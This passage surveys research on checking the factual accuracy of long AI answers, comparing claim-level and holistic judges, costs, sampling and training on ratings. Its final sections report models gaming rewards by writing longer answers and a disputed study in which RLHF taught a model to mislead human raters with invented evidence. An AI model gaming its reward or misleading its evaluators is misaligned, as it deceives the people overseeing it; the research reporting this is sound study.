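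An example shows why the weights helped with the total unsupported harm in a passage but not with its share. Suppose one passage contains only an unsupported trivial claim and another only an unsupported dangerous claim. Both score 0 when the score is a share, because all of the possible harm in each comes from unsupported claims. The total is 1 for the trivial claim and about 50 for the dangerous one.

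The weights are also less certain than the verdicts. The veterinary experts agreed less about how harmful a claim could be (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) than about whether the evidence supported it (0.62). Models' harm ratings also depended on their instructions. When the researchers removed the detailed descriptions of each rating, the correlation between Gemini 3.6 Flash's harm ratings and the experts' fell from 0.73 to 0.66.

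Weighting claims can't account for a missing warning, because there is no claim to weight. Even without the warning, the ibuprofen answer would get a perfect VetScore if its sources supported both claims.

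## Language models as judges: holistic and claim-by-claim prompts

A language model can also rate an answer holistically or claim by claim, depending on its prompt. The automated checkers described so far differ from a simple holistic prompt in many ways, such as whether they search the web, so their results don't isolate the effect of splitting an answer into claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave the same models the same questions, reference answers and candidate answers, and changed only the instructions and the reply format.

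### Four prompts for one task

The judge had to decide whether the reference supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. It did this in a single call, without searching for anything. Zhang compared four prompts:

- split the answer into claims and check each one against the reference
- rate the answer holistically for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting it
- split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one
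- split both

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three collections and paired each question with two answers, which makes 400 items per collection. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference. The other depended on the collection:

- TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and the second answer was a wrong one.
- ASQA has ambiguous questions, where a full answer covers several readings. The second answer covered only the first half of them.
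- QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, and the second answer was the first half of the list.

The correct label for a half answer was "partially supported", although everything in it was true. These are the average accuracies for the three models that ran all four prompts (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite):

| Prompt | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 97.2% | 63.1% | 95.2% |
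| Holistic | 95.6% | 75.6% | 99.4% |
| Split the reference | 97.1% | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| Split both | 97.6% | 81.9% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran the first two prompts. Across all four models, the holistic prompt beat splitting the answer by 7 to 16 points on ASQA and by 2 to 7 points on QAMPARI. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer beat the holistic prompt by 0.5 to 3 points, a statistically significant lead for two of the models. Splitting the reference beat the holistic prompt by 12.5 to 21 points on ASQA.

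A judge that approved everything on ASQA would score 50%, because half of the answers were copies of the reference. Every prompt recognised at least 94% of the copies, so nearly all of the difference comes from the half answers. This is how many of them each judge labelled correctly:

| Judge | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
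| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | – | – |

### Why splitting the answer hides what is missing

One QAMPARI question asks what Saipa, an Iranian car maker, has manufactured. The reference names five models and the half answer names two. If a judge splits the answer into claims, it gets two, both true, and none of them covers the three missing models. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled this answer "supported". If the judge splits the reference instead, it gets five claims and finds that the answer covers only two.

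A contradiction is different because the false claim is in the answer. One TruthfulQA question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the wrong answer is that you have to drive on the right. Opus rated the wrong answer "unsupported" when it split the answer into claims, but "partially supported" when it judged the answer holistically.

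The wording of the prompts could also explain the gap on ASQA. The holistic prompt lists completeness as a criterion, but the main answer-splitting prompt doesn't mention it, and neither prompt defines "partially supported". Zhang therefore tried other wordings on 50 ASQA answers. An answer-splitting prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness" scored 78% with Opus, the same as the original prompt, while three holistic prompts scored 88% to 94%.

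The form of the reply seems to matter too. When Zhang kept the holistic criteria but made the judge reply with lists of claims, Opus scored 80%, closer to its score with splitting the answer (78%) than with the ordinary holistic prompt (88%). With only 50 answers in the test, the difference between 80% and 88% is four answers.

All four prompts also asked for the verdict before the lists of claims, so a model that followed this order gave its verdict without having written out any claims. About three-quarters of the answer-splitting replies contained only the requested form. The experiment may therefore understate how well splitting can work in a checker such as FActScore, which judges the claims first.

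### When the label doesn't reward completeness

Reference-splitting succeeds on ASQA partly because of how the partial answers were made. Zhang left out half of the reference's short answers, and a judge that splits the reference checks for exactly those omissions. A user may not want the missing half. For a question about when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started, the partial answer correctly gives 28 July 1923, but it counts as incomplete because the reference also includes the start of work on the arch in 1928.

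Zhang personally labelled 60 of the items for factual correctness and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them ASQA half answers that Zhang considered supported. This reversed the ranking:

| Judge | Standard | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original labels | 53 of 60 | 55 | 59 |
| | Zhang's labels | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Original labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
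| | Zhang's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Original labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | Zhang's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The results for the first two prompts differ by only one or two items, and a single person labelled the data, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. But the reversal makes sense, because a judge that is good at flagging omissions will be marked wrong for flagging them when omissions don't count as errors.

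Zhang also tested both methods on 100 answers that language models had written to ASQA questions, each paired with a shortened version. The holistic prompt again matched the labels more often than splitting the answer did. But the labels are poor, because nobody checked that the full answers were complete, and 25 of the "shortened" versions only added a full stop to the full answer.

A bigger limitation for long answers is that Zhang's main test contains no answer with a few false claims among many true ones. The half answers in ASQA and QAMPARI contain no errors, and each wrong answer in TruthfulQA is typically a single misconception. The results apply to judging whether a fairly short answer matches a supplied reference.

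### Omissions in medical notes

A study of longer texts supports Zhang's explanation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes, which AI systems increasingly draft from recorded consultations. They took accurate notes and removed, added or altered a single fact. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the original, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%.

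They tried eight holistic designs, which varied in whether the judge had to check for completeness, whether it gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether it voted once or eight times. All eight were good at noticing added or altered facts (79% to 94%) and poor at noticing missing ones (50% to 63%). The researchers then built a system that lists the facts in the consultation transcript and checks whether the note contains each one:

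| Judge | Fact removed | Fact added or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Best holistic design | 63% | 94% |
| Listing the transcript's facts | 80% | 66% |

Each method is weak where the other is strong. A list of the transcript's facts has no line for something the note invented.

On a smaller test set, giving a holistic judge the list of facts raised its score on omissions from 57% to 63%, still below the 79% reached by a system that had to mark each fact as present or absent. Letting the holistic judge reason at length before answering also helped, but with the list and the extra reasoning it reached only 70%.

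Averaging the verdicts also loses information, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the share of facts present. In the fullest version of the system, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on this share caught 7.6% of the faulty notes. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

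Most omissions still go undetected. On the full test set, this rule caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts first and allowed it to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Neither worked well when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere.

Fox and colleagues built their answer key by listing facts from the transcripts, which could favor a system that also lists facts. However, a cruder fact-listing method with different prompts scored about as well on omissions.

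Chatbot answers are harder to check for omissions, because no transcript shows what the answer should contain. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find incomplete answers to patients' questions in MedExpert, the collection of answers about prenatal care and mental health. The AUC was 49% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. When the model wrote a checklist for each question and ticked off the items, the AUC was 50% to 51%, no better than with a single overall score. The highest AUC on HealthBench, a larger collection, was 66%, though GPT-4.1 had produced those labels by applying clinicians' criteria.

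Models and clinicians often disagreed about what an answer had left out, so a checklist may contain the wrong items and help little. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model wanted a mention of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

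### Unsupported statements in long answers

Splitting looks better when the task is to find statements that a source doesn't support. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, compared prompts on 402 human-labelled long answers based on a supplied document. An answer failed if any one claim in it lacked support. The published rates imply that about 60 answers did. For each judge, the table gives the share of failing answers it caught and, after the slash, the share of good answers it wrongly flagged:

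| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27% / 7% | 5% / 4% | 6% / 1% |
| Sentence by sentence | 53% / 31% | 31% / 4% | 47% / 12% |
| Short spans of text | 79% / 22% | 21% / 10% | 35% / 10% |

With the whole-answer prompt, Gemini and GPT-4o approved almost everything. The judges caught many more bad answers with both finer prompts, and in every case this gain was larger than the increase in false alarms, so they were not merely becoming stricter. The false alarms still matter because most of the answers were good. With the span-level prompt, Claude caught 79% of the failing answers, but only about two-fifths of its flags were correct.

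This task is closer to judging the accuracy of a long answer than Zhang's is, but the prompts differed in more than the size of the unit being judged, and the models date from 2024. Wording alone can change newer models' judgments a lot too. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a slightly modified prompt raised the share of failing answers that GPT-5 caught from 28% to 68%, and the share of good answers it wrongly flagged from 7% to 27%.

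Jacovi and colleagues handled omissions with a separate prompt for judging whether the answer properly addresses the request. For example, an answer to a request for the pros and cons of wind energy said only that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document supported every claim, but the answer failed because it was too vague.

### Agreement with human ratings

Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same whole-answer and sentence-level instructions as the physicians who rated answers to patients. When the researchers compared ratings of single sentences on the three-point scale, GPT-4o agreed more with the physicians under sentence-level instructions on correctness and on communicating risks, but not on relevance. When they combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians less than it did under whole-answer instructions on all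 three criteria.

The drop for correctness may be due to how the researchers combined the ratings, since wrongly flagging one sentence was enough to fail a whole answer. The improvement on single sentences is also uncertain, because they again used Randolph's kappa, which exaggerates agreement when raters approve nearly everything.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, report a much clearer advantage for claims. (This is a different team from the one behind FaStFact.) They studied answers to questions about videos, where the model had to cite the moment in the video or audio that supported each statement. These are the correlations with human scores on 80 answers:

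| Method | Overall score | Share of checkable sentences with a citation | Whether citations fully support the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holistic score from 1 to 5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Separate scores for the whole answer | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Separate scores for each sentence | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Claim by claim | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The human scores favor the last method because the annotators followed the same steps: they picked out checkable sentences, split them into claims and compared each claim with its citations. No annotator rated the answers holistically. The biggest gain is in the middle column, where the main task is to count sentences that have a citation. The improvement over sentence-level scores is only from 0.50 to 0.59 on whether the evidence supports the claims, which is the measure closest to fact-checking.

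### Length and style

Language models that give holistic scores can also respond to features unrelated to accuracy, such as length. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of the correctness and informativeness of 2,079 answers with scores from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. The models were less likely to give low scores to longer answers, a pattern the researchers did not see in the human ratings. It was clearest on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. The paper's introduction reports no significant length bias in these models, but its detailed results and conclusion report a bias. Older metrics that measure word overlap with a reference answer penalized long answers instead.

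The researchers also tested what they call fine-grained evaluation, which means giving the model more detailed instructions, not splitting answers into claims. It raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.55 on ASQA but had little effect on the other two collections. With the detailed instructions, GPT-4o tended to rate answers with rarer words higher. Human ratings showed no clear link with rare words on two of the three collections.

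Xian and colleagues conclude that judges also favor their own answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gemini's answers beat GPT-4o's in 47% of comparisons when Gemini was the judge, and in 26% when GPT-4o or Claude was. However, Gemini may have been a less decisive judge, since its verdicts were closer to even in other comparisons too. It preferred Claude's answers to GPT-4o's 59% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred Claude's 66% of the time and Claude preferred its own 81% of the time.

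*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also reports that judges can mistake an answer that looks rich for one with substance. Checking claims one at a time should reduce this error. Zhang tested the idea on a small scale by adding a sentence of stylistic filler to 40 TruthfulQA answers and 50 ASQA answers. With Opus and GPT-4.1 as judges, the filler changed 2% to 6% of verdicts when the judge split the answer into claims and 0% to 10% when it rated the answer holistically. Splitting was slightly more stable on ASQA and slightly less stable on TruthfulQA. A single sentence explicitly worded as filler is a mild test, though, and longer or more polished padding might affect the two prompts differently.

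### Why human raters may differ

The same instructions can affect people and models differently. When sentence ratings were combined into one verdict per answer, the physicians agreed with each other on correctness more than when they rated whole answers, by the same generous measure. But combining the ratings lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians.

People may also be less prone than models to miss omissions more often than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The texts and the task were different, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers in general don't share the models' weakness.

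The biggest difference is that Zhang's judges always had the reference, whichever prompt they used, while a person rating a chatbot answer usually doesn't have one. If claim checking helps people mainly by making them look things up, an experiment that gives both kinds of judge the evidence can't measure that benefit.

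## What claim checking costs and what partial checking saves

Claim checking costs more than holistic rating, and the difference depends mainly on how hard the evidence is to find. Recorded costs range from less than a cent per claim, when the checker already has the source, to about $13, when specialists check technical reports.

The most recent price in the table comes from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 495 claims against texts supplied with them. The other figures are for biographies, medical answers and deep research reports:

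| Date | Text | Checker | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Biography | Freelancers, using Wikipedia | $4 per biography | Min and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Medical answer | One physician, whole answer | 239 seconds per answer | Bologna and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Medical answer | One physician, up to six sentences | 460 seconds per answer | Bologna and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Deep research reports | Specialists and researchers, up to four rounds | Over 400 hours for 944 claims | Huang and colleagues |
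| May 2025 | Biography | FActScore | $0.02 per answer | Zhao and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Biography | SAFE | $0.49 per answer | Zhao and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Deep research reports | DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | $1.16 per claim | Huang and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Deep research reports | DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | $0.21 per claim | Huang and colleagues |
| October 2026 | Claims with a supplied source | GPT-6 Astra | $0.009 per claim | *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* |

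Only figures from the same study can safely be compared closely, such as the two physician times, which cover the same answers, and the two DeepFact-Eval prices, which cover the same claims. The costs for biographies can be compared roughly. Checking them by hand cost nearly 200 times as much as running FActScore, although the prices are two years apart and the biographies came from different models. Costs per claim don't compare well across studies because a claim in DeepFact is a whole sentence from a technical report, which may contain several of the small facts that FActScore counts separately.

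### What people's time costs

The biographies in the FActScore study contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model, so the $4 cost per biography comes to 10 to 15 cents per claim. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work. Min and colleagues ran their automatic version on another 6,500 biographies and estimated that human checking would have cost $26,000. At the 2025 price, checking them with FActScore would cost about $140.

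The physicians in the medical study earned $25 an hour, so each rating of a whole answer cost about $1.66 and each set of sentence ratings about $3.19. They also found the sentence task harder, rating its ease at 2.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.05 for whole answers. Full claim checking would probably cost more than twice as much as holistic rating, because these physicians rated at most six sentences per answer and didn't have to find a source for each one.

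Deep research reports are far more expensive to check. Four hundred hours for 944 claims is about 25 minutes per claim. If everyone earned the specialists' average of $30 an hour, each claim would cost about $13 to check. At this rate, a report with 300 claims would take 127 hours and cost about $3,800.

### What a 300-claim report costs to check by machine

DeepFact-Eval would cost about $348 for the same report if it checked each claim separately, $90 in groups of five and $63 in groups of ten. However, it catches about 77% of unsupported claims when checking them one at a time and only 57% in groups of ten. If 30 of the 300 claims were unsupported, it would catch about 23 by checking them separately and 17 in groups of ten. Catching each of the six additional errors would therefore cost about $48, enough to pay for roughly an hour and a half of a specialist's time.

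These prices cover only the language models. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of having AI agents fact-check false articles written by language models. Web searches, at $0.025 each, made up about two-thirds of the total. DeepFact-Eval can run up to ten searches per claim, which at the same price would add as much as $0.25 per claim, or $75 for the whole report.

The cost of running the same checker can vary widely with the price of search. In a 2026 comparison, SAFE made about 107 searches per answer, which would cost $2.67 at the *VEX-Bench* price. Zhao and colleagues, who used a different search service, recorded less than a fifth of that for SAFE's searches and language model combined.

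Reading documents is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval reads about half a million tokens (pieces of words) per claim, which account for almost nine-tenths of its language model cost. GPT-6 Astra could judge 300 claims for less than $3 when the sources were supplied. The models and texts differ, but most of the gap in cost probably comes from finding and reading documents.

Claim checking also takes time. SAFE took nearly 29 minutes per answer when it ran one step at a time, compared with 40 seconds for FActScore. Zhao and colleagues' own checker took 7 minutes and cost $0.07, partly because it searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

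### When splitting is cheaper than holistic rating

Splitting a text can even save money if a cheap model does the reading. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind VeriScore, tested this in *PremiseCheck* on comments from reviews of scientific papers. Their holistic judge, GPT-5.5, read the whole paper and estimated whether a comment was factually correct.

In their alternative, GPT-5.5 receives only the comment and rewrites it as up to six explicit claims. Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a probability instead of writing text, then compares each claim with the paper. The comment gets the score of its weakest claim. On reviews of language-technology papers, this method had an AUC of 63.0%, against 63.2% for the holistic judge, at about half the cost. Turning off GPT-5.5's reasoning reduced the cost to a quarter and left the AUC at 63.1%.

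The saving disappears if the expensive model also checks the claims. When GPT-5.5 did both jobs, the system cost 3.1 times as much as holistic judgment and was no more accurate than when Jev checked the claims.

Holistic judgment becomes much cheaper when the model reads the paper once and judges all the comments in a review together. GPT-5.5 without reasoning reached an AUC of 67.8% this way, at 7.7% of the original cost. The splitting method reached 69.0% at 20% of the original cost when it also handled all the comments together, but the difference in AUC was not statistically significant. Holistic judgment was therefore better value for finished reviews, though it didn't show which claim was wrong. All of these scores are poor, since guessing gets 50%, and the comments were much shorter than a typical long answer.

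### Checking a sample of the claims

The simplest way to save money is to check only some of the claims. Krishna and colleagues drew random samples from the complete set of clause verdicts in their summarization study. With half of the clauses, the ranking of summaries had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ranking. (The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure.) Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.89 means about 94% of pairs kept their order, and 0.78 means 89%.

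Some of this correlation is automatic, because the sampled verdicts are also part of the full set. Even if every verdict were random, half of them would correlate with the full set at about 0.5. The actual correlation is clearly higher, but sampling raised the standard deviation between raters' scores by 30% to 40%. For biomedical papers, scores based on 30% of the clauses or fewer varied more than scores for whole summaries.

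Bologna and colleagues found that ratings from three sentences per medical answer had a rank correlation above 0.8 with ratings from six. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random ratings compared the same way would give about 0.7. In the longer answers, the six sentences were themselves a sample. Rating half as many sentences would cut the time from 460 seconds to 230, just below the 239 seconds it takes to rate an answer as a whole.

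That estimate assumes that time falls in proportion to the number of sentences, but raters have to read the answer even if they judge only a few of its sentences. In Krishna and colleagues' test with planted errors, raters took a median of 116 seconds on each of the first five clauses of a summary, when they were still getting to know the story, compared with 41 seconds for clauses overall. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and those after the fifth take 41 seconds each. Checking all 20 would take about 20 minutes and checking ten would take about 13, so checking half the clauses would save only about a third of the time.

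### What a sample can miss

A sample can easily miss the only error in an answer. If an answer has *n* claims, *e* of them false, and someone checks *m* at random, the chance that the sample contains no false claims is

C(n − e, m) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For an answer with 30 claims, this gives:

| Claims checked | Misses a single false claim | Misses all of three | Misses all of six |
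|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 28% | 7% |
| 15 | 50% | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

If one of an answer's 30 claims is false, a checker that samples claims at random has to check 29 of them to have at least a 95% chance of including the false one. It may still judge that claim wrongly.

Sampling claims works much better for estimating the average precision of many answers than for judging a single one. Suppose 100 answers each have 30 claims, three of them false, so each answer's factual precision is 90%. A sample of ten claims from one answer will give a precision of 100% in 28% of cases, 90% in 47%, 80% in 22% and 70% in 3%. But if someone samples ten claims from every answer and judges them correctly, the average will usually be within about 1.5 points of 90%. A developer comparing two models can therefore avoid a lot of checking by sampling, but a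 doctor who wants to give one particular answer to a patient can't rely on it.

Krishna and colleagues also warned that partial checking may work poorly on summaries with very few errors. This didn't worry them for the systems of 2023, which made many errors, but the problem is more serious for newer models that get 95% or more of their claims right.

For finding errors, a quick check of every claim can beat a careful check of a few. These are the results of applying DeepFact-Eval's detection rates and prices to an answer with 30 claims, one of them false:

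| Method | Chance of catching the false claim | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check ten random claims separately | 26% | $11.60 |
| Check all 30 in groups of ten | 57% | $6.30 |
| Check all 30 separately | 77% | $34.80 |

### Looking where errors are likely

Checkers can also choose claims by how important or doubtful they are. For DeepFact-Bench, Huang and colleagues sorted each report's claims into five levels of importance. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from claims essential to the report's argument, 35% from key support for those claims, 20% from ordinary support and 5% from minor context. Within each level, they give extra weight to claims that an automated checker has flagged.

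For example, suppose a level has 30 claims, the checker has flagged six of them, and each flagged claim gets three times the normal weight. The chance that the first claim drawn is a flagged one rises from 20% to 43%. But an error the checker missed becomes less likely to reach a person.

A sample chosen this way contains too many doubtful claims, so it also makes the report look less accurate than it is. To estimate the report's factual precision, researchers have to give less weight to claims that were more likely to be selected.

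In *PremiseCheck*, Song and colleagues estimated how much a short list of suspicious claims might help a person by simulating an editor who reads only the three most suspicious comments on each paper. With their splitting method, the editor would find a faulty comment in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% using holistic ratings from GPT-5.5. The editor would still find nothing wrong in most of these papers.

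### Searching only when the model is unsure

Some checkers save money by skipping the search when a language model is confident of its verdict. Wan and colleagues give a formula for how this affects their checker, FaStFact. Let *N* be the number of sentences in an answer, *w* the number of sentences the model processes at a time, *M* the number of claims, *p* the share of claims the model is unsure about, and *q* the number of searches per claim:

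model calls = N/w + pM

searches = pqM

For an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore needs 37 model calls and 23 searches. If FaStFact processes the whole answer at once, has low confidence in 30% of the claims and searches once for each of those, it needs about eight calls and seven searches. In Wan and colleagues' tests, FaStFact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. An older checker called FacTool used even fewer (4,500), but it rated the answers far too highly.

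*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind MontageLie) combines this idea with grouping. Its checker groups claims about the same person or event so that they can share evidence, and it searches only if it is unsure about at least one claim in the group. The best version averaged about three searches per answer, compared with 16 for VeriFastScore and 107 for SAFE.

A model can be confident about a claim and still be wrong. In the same study, models that judged claims without searching accepted between 41% and 97% of the unsupported ones. Even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% on one test set and 42% on the other. EAVer's best version accepted 42% and 36%, about the same as VeriFastScore (38% and 36%). It therefore saved most of the searches but didn't catch more errors overall.

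### Sending hard claims to a better model

Another approach is to have a cheap model judge every claim and pass only the uncertain ones to an expensive model. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims and Jev cost 187 times less. Using GPT-6 Astra only when Jev was unsure cut the cost to $2.92, which implies that about a third of the claims went to GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was about the same as with GPT-6 Astra alone (74.1% versus 73.8%).

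The savings may have little to do with the cheap model's confidence signal. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) points out that in that experiment they came from the share of claims passed on to the expensive model, not from the signal. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but Jev alone accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. Replacing GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with Jev's could therefore let more errors through even if overall accuracy stays the same.

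A stricter rule is safer but saves less. Hobbs and Hinson's company makes a checker that accepts a claim without using its most expensive model only if two cheap models are both confident that the source supports it. Of 29,320 claims, this rule settled 20% and left the other 80% to the expensive model. The verdicts it settled were right 98.7% of the time.

Holistic judging can save money in the same way. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Jev to choose the better of two answers and passed 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder collections, however, 74% of the pairs went to GPT-6, and the combination cost only a quarter less than GPT-6 alone.

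The cut-off for passing a case on has to suit the text. Setting it cautiously with about 100 locally labeled examples reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Those labels add to the cost, which matters more for a small project than a large one.

Sending only uncertain cases to a stronger model also fails if the cheap model can't identify which ones are hard. When Song and colleagues used Jev to judge whole review comments on language-technology papers, it did no better than guessing. Sending the 70% of comments it rated most suspicious to GPT-5.5 cost about three-quarters as much as using GPT-5.5 for all of them, but the AUC was 4 points lower.

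### Reviewing only disputed verdicts

Experts can save time by reviewing only the claims where an automated checker disagrees with them. In DeepFact, specialists first labeled all 621 claims in the test set, which took 65.5% of their total time. They then had 361 claims to review in the first audit (21.1% of the total time), 247 in the second (7.7%) and 182 in the third (5.7%).

The specialists also reviewed claims faster, taking about 55% as long per claim in the first audit as in the first round, and 30% as long in the later two audits. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the specialists' growing familiarity with the reports and evidence.

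The first audit took about a third as long as the original labeling and raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 60.8% to 80.4%. In a simulation, auditing a random quarter of the disputes in every round gave a final accuracy of 76.2%. Auditing three-quarters gave 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from auditing all of them.

Specialists have to label every claim before their labels can be compared with the checker's, so reviewing disputes doesn't avoid the most time-consuming step. They could save most of that time by labeling only the claims the checker flags, but the study didn't test how many errors they would then miss.

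## Training models on holistic and claim-level ratings

Training a model on a rating can reveal what the rating fails to measure. If raters favor long answers, for example, training on their ratings will make answers longer, whether or not they become more accurate.

### How a rating becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a score called a *reward*. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose four answers have a factual precision of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.75, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the last two. People can't rate every answer during training, so developers who want to train on human preferences first build a *reward model*, which learns from pairs of answers to give the preferred one a higher score. They usually also penalize the trained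 model for drifting too far from the original:

training goal = average reward − β × distance from the original model

### Feedback on parts of an answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected overall preferences and detailed feedback from the same workers. The answers were about 100 words long and drew on supplied passages. For the preferences, workers compared four whole answers to each question, two at a time. For the detailed feedback, they marked irrelevant phrases, sentences with factual errors, and missing information in one answer. Each task took about six minutes per question.

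The researchers then trained T5-large, a small model that is now obsolete, on each kind of feedback. Workers found fewer factual errors in answers from the model trained on the detailed feedback. They also judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of 200 comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of comparisons and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

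Whole-answer preferences were also harder to learn. The reward model trained on them picked the human-preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, while the one trained to compare completeness was right 70.9% of the time.

Unlike the preferences, the detailed feedback both located errors and named their type. A separate experiment on toxic language tested the effect of location alone. The same automatic scorer rated either a whole short text or each sentence as the model wrote it. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text scores and to 0.081 with sentence scores. Locating a problem therefore seems to help training, at least for toxicity.

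### How models game holistic ratings

Writing more is often the easiest way to raise a holistic rating. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length produced most of the improvement that chatbots normally get from training on preferences.

Some remedies for overlong answers work well. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one test. With a reward rescaled to discourage needless length, the average was only 1,178 tokens, and the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two earlier fixes made reward models less accurate and more than doubled their failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

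Raters miss more errors in assertive text, so training on their ratings could also teach a model to sound convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long stories. A model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and people had three minutes to check its choice against the story.

After a model was trained with a reward model based on Arena votes, people approved its answers 9.4 points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 70.2% of its answers after training, up from 46.7%. The evidence it invented, such as statistics, was more convincing after training.

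In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems in the code. During training, the model received so little of each story that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model received none of it. When they gave both models enough of the story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the original restrictions on story text, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

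They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human tests, so misleading answers could still arise in ordinary training, but the original figures are a poor guide to how often. A reward model without access to the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer without looking anything up is also judging mostly by how convincing it sounds.

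### How models game claim precision

At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to reward Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, then:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

*R* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. These are the averages on six sets of questions:

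| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

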